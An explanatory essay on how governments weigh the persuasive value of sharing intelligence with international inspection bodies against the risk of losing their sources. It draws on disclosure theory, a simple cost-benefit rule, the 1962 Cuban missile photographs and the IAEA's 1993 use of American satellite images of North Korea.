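# Sharing intelligence with international inspection bodies: persuasion against the protection of sources

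## What do inspection bodies need from national intelligence?

An international inspection body checks whether states keep an arms control treaty or obey a disarmament demand of the UN Security Council. Its inspectors visit reactors, factories and laboratories, measure what they find and compare it with what the state has declared. Governments watch the same states in secret, with satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and sometimes learn of a weapons programme that no inspector has seen. A government can then give its evidence to the inspection body, which may be able to investigate on site, and whose findings other governments are more likely to believe. But the evidence may also show the accused state how the government obtained it, and the government could then lose its sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques it uses to collect intelligence.

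An inspection body's need for national intelligence depends on what it is allowed to do on its own, which varies a good deal from body to body.

### The bodies and their powers

The oldest of these bodies is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any breach to the agency's head, the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states, decides most questions by simple majority, and reports any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council.

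The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear work. UNSCOM could inspect undeclared sites anywhere in Iraq and answered only to the Council. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), also answered to the Council, had similar rights, and worked inside Iraq from November 2002 until just before the invasion in March 2003.

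The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. It inspects declared weapons stocks and chemical plants, and its Executive Council of 41 member states considers doubts about compliance. The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for sound waves and radioactive traces from nuclear explosions. It passes the data to its member states, which interpret it themselves. It cannot yet carry out inspections because the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has not entered into force.

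In all of these bodies, technical staff establish facts and governments decide what follows. So intelligence may be needed both to direct inspectors to the right building, which takes little more than an address, and to persuade a council of governments, which usually takes much more detail.

### Who finds and who checks

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes inspection bodies and national intelligence agencies as complementary. Because inspectors have legitimacy, states let them onto their territory, where they can verify declared activities and confirm or disprove an allegation of cheating. Intelligence agencies lack this access, but they are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of a hidden programme. Inspectors therefore need agencies to share those signs with them, and Acton concludes that such sharing is critical to effective verification,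 despite its risks to both sides.

Iraq before 1991 shows what inspectors miss without national intelligence. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which follows the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed beforehand, and they must give between a day and a week of notice for most visits. At the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written largely at American national laboratories, reports that elsewhere on the site Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, enriched uranium and worked on a component for setting off a bomb. Some of this work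 took place in buildings next door to those the inspectors were visiting.

After the war the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights, and member states began to tell them where to go. Their information alerted the first IAEA team to suspect places within Tuwaitha and to a plant at Tarmiya. It guided the second team to equipment that Iraq was hiding, and the sixth to a store of documents on the weapons programme. The Tarmiya tip was partly wrong. The team's briefers told it to look for enrichment by gas centrifuge, but the plant turned out to be for electromagnetic separation, a quite different process. This fits the general point Bowen, Dover and Goodman make in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* that outsiders can often locate the buildings of a weapons programme but find it much harder to establish what happens inside them.

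Inspectors therefore need a location most of all, and even a well-founded suspicion may be useless to them without one. In the year before the Gulf War, governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its secret centrifuge programme, but none of them gave the IAEA evidence it could use. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that this may have been partly because the evidence pointed to no particular site, so the agency could not have acted on it. A location is also useful only if inspectors have the right to go there. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up the Tarmiya lead a year earlier under its ordinary powers, at least without much stronger evidence.

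Acton's picture seems to warrant some reservation, because intelligence agencies are not uniformly good at their half of the work. Bowen and his co-authors, introducing the journal issue in which Acton's article appeared, conclude from three of the other articles that the United States has more often been wrong than right in predicting when a country might acquire a nuclear capability. Inspectors do not ask for such forecasts. Agencies have had successes in the narrower task of finding sites, including a reactor in Syria and an enrichment plant near the Iranian city of Qom, though the sites they missed are harder to count.

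The other reservation is that an inspection body can lose legitimacy by using intelligence. Bowen and colleagues note that this use has been contentious, above all at the IAEA, because other states doubt the motives of the governments that supply the intelligence. Hibbs (2012), in *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards*, reports that the United States and its allies had supplied nearly all the intelligence pointing to nuclear weapons work in Iran, and that Russian intelligence agencies feared the IAEA could become a tool of those countries. If enough states come to share that fear, the inspectors will bring less legitimacy to the partnership than Acton's account assumes.

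The IAEA has somewhat reduced its dependence on national intelligence. In Iraq, it adopted environmental sampling, a technique previously confined to intelligence services, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of nuclear material. It also now judges a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, an approach that the IAEA (2014) calls the state-level concept. According to Hibbs, the agency's file on a country may combine the state's own declarations, inspection results, commercial satellite pictures, trade data and intelligence from other governments. However, intelligence may be the only source of information about a site that no inspector has visited and no open source mentions.

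### What the evidence gives away

Intelligence services sort what they collect by how they collect it, and each sort betrays its origin in a different way.

Imagery intelligence consists of pictures, mostly from satellites and aircraft, that show construction, traffic, cooling towers and hurried excavation. It is usually the easiest kind to share, since every government knows that satellites pass overhead. But a picture can reveal how sharp the camera is, when it was looking and which site interested the analysts. When President Trump published an American photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch in August 2019, amateur satellite trackers soon identified the satellite that had taken it. The satellite stays in orbit after such a disclosure, but a state that knows about it can time outdoor work to avoid it or put a roof over the work.

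Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. It can show who gave an order, or what a procurement agent was trying to buy. Showing an intercept word for word reveals to the speakers which line or cipher has been compromised, and they can stop using it the same day.

Sharing human intelligence, which comes from informants, defectors and the papers they carry out, puts people in danger. If twelve officials have read a leaked document, the security service has twelve suspects. But human sources often provide the best evidence of what a building is for and what its owners intend, so the intelligence most likely to persuade a doubtful government is often the most dangerous to share.

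### What the law lets the bodies receive

No rule obliges a state to share its intelligence with the IAEA. Article VIII of the IAEA Statute says each member "should" make available such information as would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", which leaves the choice with the member. The article is also poorly suited to secret evidence. Its drafters evidently had scientific exchange in mind, since another paragraph requires the agency to make what it receives available "in an accessible form", which a government handing over an intercept would not want. Protection for sources has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the staff's duty of confidentiality under the Statute and from handling rules the agency has developed since.

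What the agency may do with a tip depends on the rules for special inspections, which go beyond routine ones and can reach places the state never declared. The IAEA model agreement allows a special inspection if the agency considers the information the state has provided, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency to do its job. That test does not mention outside intelligence, but such intelligence can still matter a great deal. A satellite picture of an undeclared building, for example, may lead the agency to find the state's explanations inadequate. The agency must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the Board can call on it to comply without delay, provided the Board decides that the action is "essential and urgent".

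The Board may report a state to the Security Council once it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, though it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. It need not find that the state is building a bomb, or that the intelligence is true.

In November 1991 the agency's staff proposed that the Director General could ask for a special inspection on the basis of another country's intelligence. Their paper to the Board listed scientific journals, export data and information collected by member states "through national means" among the things that might prompt a request. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, adding that they "should only occur on rare occasions", but did not mention intelligence from third parties. Rosenthal and colleagues report that Germany and Belgium complained of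 the omission. The German delegate insisted that the Director General had the authority and the responsibility to use all information, whatever its source, after assessing it critically. France thought the agreed wording already allowed this. The Board never settled the point in words, but it did so in practice a year later, when it accepted the agency's use of outside information in asking for a special inspection in North Korea. Before that the agency had carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, at the Romanian government's request.

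Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that opens more places to inspectors and lets them seek access when they have a question or find an inconsistency. Inspectors can follow up a tip more easily in a state that has signed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper, since Article IX lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The requesting state must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The Executive Council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only by a three-quarters majority and only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

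The CTBT explicitly provides for the use of intelligence from national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites. A member may base a request for an on-site inspection on the treaty's own monitoring network, on technical information from national technical means, or on both. The state must have obtained the intelligence in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, including respect for the sovereignty of states. On the ordinary reading of the term, a spy's report does not qualify as national technical means. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to vote for the inspection within four days of the request.

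These voting rules affect how much a government has to reveal. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, so the accuser can withhold most of its evidence. The test ban treaty would require 30 governments to approve an inspection. The accuser would have four days to convince them, and many would have no intelligence of their own to compare with its evidence.

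### Four audiences

A government that decides to share intelligence must also decide with whom. The smallest audience is a few officials of the secretariat, the inspection body's permanent staff. The paper of November 1991 proposed a small unit directly under the Director General to assess incoming information, and a government can brief a few such officials without telling anyone else. These officials can plan inspections but cannot condemn anybody. They are also international civil servants, whom the IAEA must recruit on as wide a geographical basis as possible, so the government is trusting people it did not choose.

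The governing board can condemn a state, but information shared with it is much more likely to leak. Its members are governments, some friendly to the accused and some with capable intelligence services that will study whatever they see. In November 2011 the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave the Board details of suspected weapons work in Iran, based partly on other states' intelligence. Hibbs observes that this effectively made the allegations public, and Russia objected that it had badly set back diplomacy.

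The accused state learns something even when nobody intends to inform it. Inspectors must name a building when they ask to enter it, so the state then knows that someone has noticed the place and can try to find out who and how. If the inspectors ask the state to explain a particular document or photograph, it will want to see that too.

Publishing intelligence reaches voters and parliaments, whose support a government may need for sanctions or war, but it cannot be undone. It does the least damage when the accused state already knows what has been discovered. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, France and Britain released previously secret intelligence on Iran's enrichment plant near Qom. According to Bowen and colleagues, Iran had by then realised that foreign agencies had found the site, and had sent the IAEA a short, vague letter admitting that it was building a second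 plant.

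## How does a government weigh persuasion against the loss of a source?

Releasing the intelligence on Qom was a fairly easy decision, because Iran already knew that foreign agencies had found the plant. More often the accused state does not know what a government has seen, and showing the evidence would reveal it. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma, in which sharing information would help enforce a rule but harm the state that shares it. Nuclear proliferation is one of their main cases, and they find the same dilemma in war crimes trials and in disputes over trade and foreign investment.

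### When there is a dilemma

Their theory starts from a state that has seen a violation others have missed or only partly seen. The state can stay silent or disclose what it knows. By disclosing, it hopes to gain the incrimination benefit, which depends on the evidence leading others to act against the violation. They may impose sanctions, or the exposure alone may make the violator stop and deter others considering the same thing.

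A government has to weigh the persuasive value of sharing intelligence against the harm it suffers when those it watches change their behaviour because of the disclosure. Even when no informant is harmed, developing a new source is very expensive.

States other than the accused can also adapt to a disclosure. Carnegie and Carson point out that if a government publishes satellite pictures of one country's hidden nuclear site, other countries with something to hide may move it underground. Adaptation can also weaken the case that the disclosure was meant to support. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who were then able to go back to the mass graves and scatter the evidence. As a result, Germany lost some of the proof that it wanted others to act on.

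A government faces a dilemma only if it has much to gain and much to lose by disclosing intelligence. It can publish if it would lose nothing, and it stays silent if it gains nothing from enforcement, perhaps because the violator is an ally. Carnegie and Carson describe two situations in which a government loses little by disclosing. In the first, the target cannot adapt. For example, a country may learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear plant but lack the money to rebuild the plant underground. In the second, the target will adapt whatever the government does, because a leak or a technical advance is about to expose the method or because the target already knows it.

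Qom fits the second description only roughly, because Iran did not necessarily know how foreign agencies had found the plant. If the published details had pointed to a particular engineer, the agencies could still have lost a source.

The theory is hard to test because outsiders can seldom observe how much a disclosure would persuade or how much it would harm sources. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help to organise international pressure, but they kept the evidence to themselves. Carnegie and Carson treat this as a disclosure dilemma. However, governments also stay silent for reasons unrelated to their sources, and outsiders cannot tell the reason from the silence alone. An independent record of what a disclosure gained and lost would help, and something close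 to one exists for Cuba in 1962.

### Why the conclusion alone is seldom enough

A government can try to persuade without exposing a source by sharing its conclusions and removing the revealing details, which intelligence officers call "scrubbing". Carnegie and Carson think that these sanitised disclosures often fail, partly because the recipient needs the details. In their example, a government tells a peacekeeping mission that one side has broken a ceasefire. Without knowing where or when this happened, or what the evidence is, the mission can neither confirm the claim nor collect more evidence of its own.

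This objection applies less to inspectors, who mainly need an address, than to the governments that oversee them. An address does not usually reveal whether it came from a satellite, an intercept or an informant. But such details are much more useful to a board that must decide whether to condemn a state based on the intelligence itself.

The other reason for failure is distrust. The accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, and its audience knows this. The audience can judge to some extent how reliable the evidence is if the government reveals how it got it, but if the government reveals only its conclusion, the audience cannot tell an honest accuser from one looking for a pretext. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Carnegie and Carson quote, considers it reasonable for a recipient in this position to suspect manipulation. Scrubbing therefore lowers the adaptation cost but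 also the incrimination benefit, sometimes by more.

A government could also show the raw evidence only to close allies. This can work if those allies can act by themselves, for example because they are the only manufacturers of a part that the weapons programme needs, but not if a larger group makes the decision. At the IAEA, 18 votes make a majority when all 35 members of the Board of Governors vote. Carnegie and Carson suggest that the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia. Even if all its closest intelligence partners had seats that year, the United States would be far short of 18 votes. Carnegie and Carson conclude that governments in this position most commonly disclose nothing.

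One proposed remedy is an inspection body with a confidentiality system, meaning rules, staff limits and secure storage for information that it must not pass on. The government gives the sensitive details only to this body, which checks them and announces a conclusion in its own name. Other governments have less reason to distrust that conclusion than the government's own claim. The system has to make a leak unlikely enough for sharing to be worth the risk, and how unlikely a leak must be depends on what the government stands to gain.

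### A rule for deciding

Carnegie and Carson state the choice in words: a government shares its information when the benefits exceed the costs. A simple version in symbols helps to show what the answer depends on. The government should disclose if

ΔP × V > q × S

Here ΔP is the rise in the probability that others will act, V is the value of that action to the government, q is the probability that the government will lose the source because of the disclosure, and S is the value of the source. Both probabilities are changes from what would happen if the government said nothing, so saying nothing scores zero.

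Suppose that action is worth 100 and the source 80. These numbers, and the probabilities in the table, are purely illustrative.

| Option | Rise in probability of action | Probability of losing the source | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50 | 72 | −22 |
| Confidential sharing with an inspection body | 0.35 | 0.20 | 35 | 16 | +19 |
| Bare conclusion, without evidence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 4 | +1 |

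Public release is the worst choice because it almost certainly destroys a valuable source, even though it persuades the most people. Confidential sharing persuades fewer people but keeps the source safe four times out of five. Giving only the conclusion carries little risk but achieves so little that it is barely better than silence.

The ranking changes with the stakes. If the source is still worth 80, public release is better than silence once action is worth more than 144, and better than confidential sharing once action is worth more than about 373. A government that thinks it is preventing a nuclear war may therefore be right to publish even if it is nearly certain to lose the source. The ranking also depends on how well the inspection body keeps secrets. If action is worth 100, confidential sharing stops being worthwhile when the chance of losing the source exceeds about 44% (35 divided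 by 80).

Because q counts only the extra risk, the rule also covers a source that will probably be lost anyway. If the government already puts the probability of losing the source at 0.85, and publishing raises it to 0.90, publishing adds an expected loss of only 4. The net value of public release rises from −22 to +46. Carnegie and Carson see no dilemma in this case because the target will adapt whether or not the government publishes.

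The rule treats each disclosure as if it were the only one, but inspections can last for years and a government may use the same source many times. If each disclosure carries an independent 5% risk of exposing the source, the chance of losing the source over ten disclosures is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 20% per disclosure, as in the table's middle row, the chance is about 89%.

In practice the risks of separate disclosures are probably not independent. A security service can compare several disclosures and look for people who had access to all of them, so the fifth may be more dangerous than the first. An insecure inspection body could also expose every disclosure in a single leak. But if a source has come through nine disclosures unharmed, that is some evidence that the body keeps secrets well and that the tenth will be safer than the government first thought. The simple calculation is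 still useful, but a government that judges each disclosure separately will tend to underestimate the total risk.

A government also has a reason to brief an inspection body in confidence first. It can still publish later if the body does nothing, but it cannot take back a publication. The table leaves out this advantage, so it probably undervalues confidential sharing.

### What others infer from silence

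The rule gives silence a value of zero, which assumes that nobody draws a conclusion from it. Economists have studied when people do draw conclusions from silence, mainly by looking at sellers who know more than their customers.

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider a seller who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the buyer can check whatever the seller reveals. Their argument also applies to an accuser. In a simple example, a suspected violation has a seriousness score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The accusing government has evidence that would prove the true score and loses nothing by showing it. A council knows that the government has this evidence, and the government wants the council to think the violation is as serious as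 possible.

If governments in this position always stayed silent, the council would assume the average, 50. But any government with evidence scoring above 50 would then do better to show it. Once the council realises this, it concludes that a silent government's evidence scores between 0 and 50, and lowers its estimate to 25. Now every government with evidence above 25 has a reason to show it, and the council lowers its estimate again. The process stops only when the council treats silence as a sign of the weakest possible evidence.

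*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985), a paper about company managers and investors, showed that this reasoning fails if the audience does not know whether there is any evidence to show. In the example of the council, if there is only an even chance that the government has evidence, silence may mean that its evidence is weak or that it has none. By the same steps as before, a government with evidence below about 41 keeps quiet, and the council's estimate after silence settles at about 41 instead of falling to zero. If the council is 90% sure that the government has evidence, both figures drop to about 24.

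This gives intelligence agencies a reason, apart from protecting any particular source, to refuse all comment on what they have. If they said "we have nothing" whenever it was true, their silence on other occasions would amount to an admission. A government that announces a bare conclusion, saying it has proof that it cannot show, also gives up the uncertainty that protected it, and its audience may decide that the proof is poor. In the illustrative figures above, if the announcement lowered the probability of action by 0.05 instead of raising it by the same amount, the net value would fall from +1 to −9.

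The government can reply that it is protecting its sources. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) analyses what happens when disclosure harms the discloser by an amount the audience knows. On the same scale of 0 to 100, if showing the evidence does the government harm equivalent to 20 points, any government with evidence below 40 stays silent, and the council's estimate after silence is 20. If the harm reaches 50, nobody discloses and the council learns nothing from silence. Source protection is therefore a good defence of silence when the audience believes that the source is valuable. But a government with weak evidence can offer the same defence, and the council usually cannot check how much the source is worth.

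The Soviet Union misread American silence in this way in October 1962. On 18 October its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured President Kennedy that Soviet military aid to Cuba was defensive. Kennedy had known about the missiles there for two days but did not mention them, and Gromyko apparently took his silence to mean that he did not know.

### The photographs of Cuba

Kennedy's evidence came from the U-2, a high-flying American spy plane. On 14 October a U-2 crossed Cuba in six minutes and took 928 photographs, the best sharp enough to show objects about three feet across. By the next evening photographic interpreters were almost certain they could see large surface-to-surface missiles. Kennedy and a few advisers spent the following week deciding what to do, and tried to keep the Soviet Union from learning what they knew. On 22 October Kennedy announced on television the discovery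 and a naval "quarantine" to stop further deliveries.

A few hours earlier, American envoys had called on the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. Each envoy brought a CIA officer with copies of the photographs. The agency had asked these officers to record how their audiences responded. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates and had taken the photographs to Paris himself, compiled their accounts for the agency's internal journal in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972). The officers were judging their own briefings, which calls for a little caution, but the accounts do not make the photographs look especially persuasive.

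The allies already trusted Kennedy and hardly needed the photographs. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at the pictures for a few seconds and said that if Kennedy was convinced, "That was good enough for him." President de Gaulle told Kennedy's envoy, the former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, that he did not need such evidence, though he then examined the photographs closely with a reading glass. That evening Acheson read a statement to the NATO council. Kent had instructions not to show the council any photographs, so he passed round only an unclassified map of the missiles' range. Nobody asked about sources or expressed any doubt.

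British newspapers were much harder to convince. According to Kent, almost all of them were sceptical the morning after the speech. They mentioned the approaching American elections and the earlier failures of American intelligence over Cuba. This is the distrust of an interested party that Carnegie and Carson describe. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, had feared that Kennedy was passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons. He admitted he had been wrong after a CIA officer, Chester Cooper, showed him the photographs.

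The American embassy in London pressed for publication, and Cooper obtained permission to show the pictures on television without place names or the number of sites. He then also gave sanitised copies to the press. Time's *Quarantining the News* noted that, as a result, the first published photographs of the missile sites came from London, not Washington. Cooper thought the journalists at his briefing left convinced.

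Sanitised disclosure seems to have worked here, though Carnegie and Carson expect it to fail. But the embassy removed details that its audience did not need. Newspaper readers could learn whether there were missiles in Cuba without the name of the nearest town, which an inspector would need. The photographs were also not the only thing that changed British minds that day, since the BBC used them to illustrate a speech in which the Foreign Secretary strongly supported the United States.

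In Paris, André Fontaine of *Le Monde* had written a column doubting the American claims. Kent offered to show him the sanitised photographs, but warned him that he would have to take it on faith that the landscape was Cuban. Fontaine said he was willing to believe it because Fidel Castro had just complained of American aircraft over Cuba. His next article grudgingly accepted that the missiles were there, citing Castro's complaint and the fact that the British government and press believed the photographs. So he was convinced largely by confirmation from people who had less reason than Kennedy to support the American case.

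The photographs could hardly have convinced anyone without an interpreter's explanation. An ordinary viewer might recognise an airfield, but the missile sites looked like a few cylinders and trucks in a clearing, and the versions in newspapers and on television were so blurred that even an expert would have struggled. Kent concluded that nearly everyone had relied on the word of a handful of interpreters. This doesn't fit the economic models well, because they assume that an audience can check what it sees. The public could see only that the United States had produced photographs and that experts in other governments who had looked at them closely did not object.

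The most famous showing of the photographs was at the UN Security Council on 25 October. A memorandum in the CIA's *The Aftermath* records that the government had left decisions about disclosing photographs to the CIA's director, who sent his chief photographic interpreter and another senior officer to New York to help the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson. Stevenson challenged the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, to say whether there were missiles in Cuba. When Zorin refused, Stevenson displayed enlarged photographs of the sites. Zorin dismissed them as forgeries. He could point to an incident in April 1961, when Stevenson, misled by his own government, had shown a UN committee a photograph of a supposedly Cuban aircraft that belonged to a CIA operation. Stevenson answered the charge of forgery by proposing that a UN team visit the sites.

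The display embarrassed the Soviet Union before a large audience, but it is hard to say what else it achieved. The Council did not vote on any resolution, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed one. The Organization of American States had endorsed the quarantine two days earlier, and the main allies had given their support before that. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, under pressure from the quarantine and the threat of invasion, and in return for American promises, including a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey. The photographs made the American position much easier to defend in public, but it is less clear whether they changed the outcome, since the allies had already accepted Kennedy's word.

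### What the CIA thought it had lost

Carnegie and Carson quote two CIA memoranda of March 1963 on the damage from disclosure. The first, dated 13 March, came from Kent's own office, which complained that the crisis had "goaded" American intelligence into revealing how it worked, from collection and analysis to its part in policy decisions, so that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." On 29 March the director circulated a formal damage assessment titled *Disclosures of US Intelligence Methodology*. Its conclusion, which he called "obvious," was that the public disclosures had impaired the United States' ability to collect intelligence.

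The U-2 photographs of Cuba revealed more than the aircraft's existence, which both the Soviet Union and Castro already knew about. The Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 over its own territory in 1960, and Castro was complaining about the flights over Cuba. But the photographs also showed how much detail the cameras could capture, and the publicity around them showed how quickly the interpreters worked and what they looked for. For example, Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba formed a six-pointed star that anyone familiar with such pictures recognised at once. A builder who knew this could choose another layout. On Carnegie and Carson's account, a disclosure should do little harm when the target already knows the method. This exception applies only if the target already knows everything the disclosure would reveal.

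An intelligence agency's assessment of the damage from losing a source also calls for some caution. The agency suffers the loss, while presidents and diplomats get most of the benefit of sharing the intelligence, so it has every reason to judge the damage serious. The passages that Carnegie and Carson quote do not quantify the damage.

The United States also disclosed intelligence to persuade its own public. On 6 February 1963, seven weeks before the damage assessment, Kennedy had more photographs declassified for a televised briefing by Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and John Hughes of the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the DIA, Hughes had shown the material to a congressional committee that morning to reassure it that the Soviet missiles and bombers had gone, and it was so well received that Kennedy wanted the public to see it. Coleman, in *Robert McNamara's Special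 Briefing on Cuba*, writes that the briefing presented the intelligence "in unprecedented detail", after growing criticism in Congress. Some of the harm that worried the CIA in March may well have come from this broadcast. If so, that harm should not be counted against the October effort to win over allies or the UN.

On 14 June 1963, American intelligence analysts warned in *Situation and Prospects in Cuba*, an estimate the State Department has since published, that the Soviets now knew far more about American sources and methods. If the Soviets tried to bring missiles back, they could hide them better during shipment and deployment, and could avoid many of the signs that American analysts would be relying on. The chances of detection might be lower than in 1962, even though the United States was now more alert. The analysts nevertheless thought another attempt unlikely. Aerial surveillance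 remained a major deterrent, because the Soviets could not be sure of escaping it.

The analysts thought adaptation had made the source less reliable but had not destroyed it. The simple rule, which counts a source as either kept or lost, would overstate this kind of loss. The stakes in October 1962 were high enough to justify publication under almost any plausible numbers, even if the damage had been much worse. The Soviet Union never returned the missiles to Cuba, so nobody found out how well it could have hidden them. But in 1970 it began building a submarine base at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast, and a U-2 photographed the construction.

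## What happened when the IAEA's board was shown satellite images of North Korea?

In October 1962 the accusing government displayed the photographs itself, but in February 1993 the IAEA's own staff showed the Board of Governors American satellite pictures of a North Korean nuclear centre. Three days later the Board called for access to two sites in the pictures. The agency already had laboratory evidence that North Korea had misreported its plutonium, so the case shows unusually clearly what intelligence adds to inspectors' work.

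### Two gloves that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, nearly five years late. In May it sent the agency a list of its nuclear material and plants. The list included a "Radiochemical Laboratory" at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. This was a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. North Korea said it had used the unfinished plant only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

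Inspectors took samples of this plutonium and of the waste left over from separating it. The mix of isotopes in both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match, but these did not. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, explained the problem to the Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown inspectors. Blix compared the  samples to two gloves from different pairs, whose partners must be somewhere else. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times instead of once, but they could not establish whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

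North Korea had allowed the sampling, apparently without realising how much it would reveal. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, the agency official Demetrius Perricos recalls that the agency had acquired the techniques so quickly, through its work in Iraq, that few outsiders knew of them. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019), the retired CIA analyst Froscher writes that the United States and other countries helped the agency evaluate the samples. So although the inspectors collected this evidence themselves, it was not wholly independent of the government that had supplied the satellite images.

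### What the satellites had recorded

Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. To find where the waste had gone, the agency turned to third-party information, or information about an inspected state that comes from neither that state nor the agency's inspectors.

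One lead pointed to Building 500, near the reprocessing plant. Two agency officials visited it on 14 September 1992. Their hosts told them it had a single storey, and they saw some military equipment but nothing nuclear. The agency later saw satellite pictures, taken during construction, that showed another storey underneath, which landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested a store for nuclear waste.

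The pictures also showed an older site across the road from a waste store that North Korea had shown to inspectors. In the autumn of 1992 somebody covered it with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs there. The agency recognised the layout because it had seen a very similar waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq. According to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon*, the two were alike because the Soviet Union had helped the countries that bought its research reactors to build waste sites of this type.

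Blix did not tell the Security Council who had supplied the pictures. Froscher names the United States, as does Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an extract from a history that the IAEA published. The fullest account of the American decision is Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a chapter by three former officials who worked on the crisis. CIA analysts fought the State Department to prevent disclosure, until the CIA's director, Robert Gates, authorised it to strengthen the international case against North Korea. The incoming Clinton administration kept to his decision.

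The chapter does not give the analysts' reasons, though the obvious one is source protection. As with Cuba, disclosure stood to harm the CIA and help the diplomats, but this time the CIA's own director settled the dispute in the diplomats' favour.

The accounts differ slightly on timing. Brookings dates the first briefings with satellite photography to the end of 1992, but Blix described third-party information about waste sites as the background to the September visit. Both accounts can be right if the United States first gave the agency a location and showed it the photographs only after the visit failed to settle the matter. Holding back the photographs at first would have made sense for a government worried about exposing its sources.

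### The closed session

At a meeting in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December, Blix asked North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, to let his staff visit the two sites informally and take samples, which he thought would be less dramatic than a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military. In January it also objected that the agency was relying on information from a third party. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection. Brookings dates this request to late January, but the agency's documents show that at that point it had only warned North Korea that the request might come.

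Choi returned to Vienna for the weekend of 20 and 21 February. According to Brookings, Blix warned him during ten hours of talks that the Board would see satellite pictures of North Korea trying to hide nuclear activities. Choi still refused access. Blix had therefore told North Korea about the pictures, and given it a chance to make showing them unnecessary by granting access, before any other government on the Board saw them.

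The Board met behind closed doors on 22 February. Blix said this was because the agency's experts would be presenting confidential safeguards information, which its agreement with North Korea obliged it to protect. The rule was meant to protect the inspected state's data, but it also kept the American pictures out of the newspapers. It did not keep them from the states most likely to learn from them. The 35 governments with seats at the meeting included Libya, which Brookings lists among the countries known to want nuclear weapons of their own, and a North Korean delegation was there to argue back.

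Accounts differ on who presented the images. Blix said that experts from the secretariat gave the Board the details. Brookings describes agency officials displaying grainy black-and-white photographs. North Korea later claimed that Blix himself had shown slides. In all three accounts, the agency presented the images and no American did. This was a large change from 1962, because the Board was hearing from an organisation that had been inside the country and one of the two buildings, and had found discrepancies of its own.

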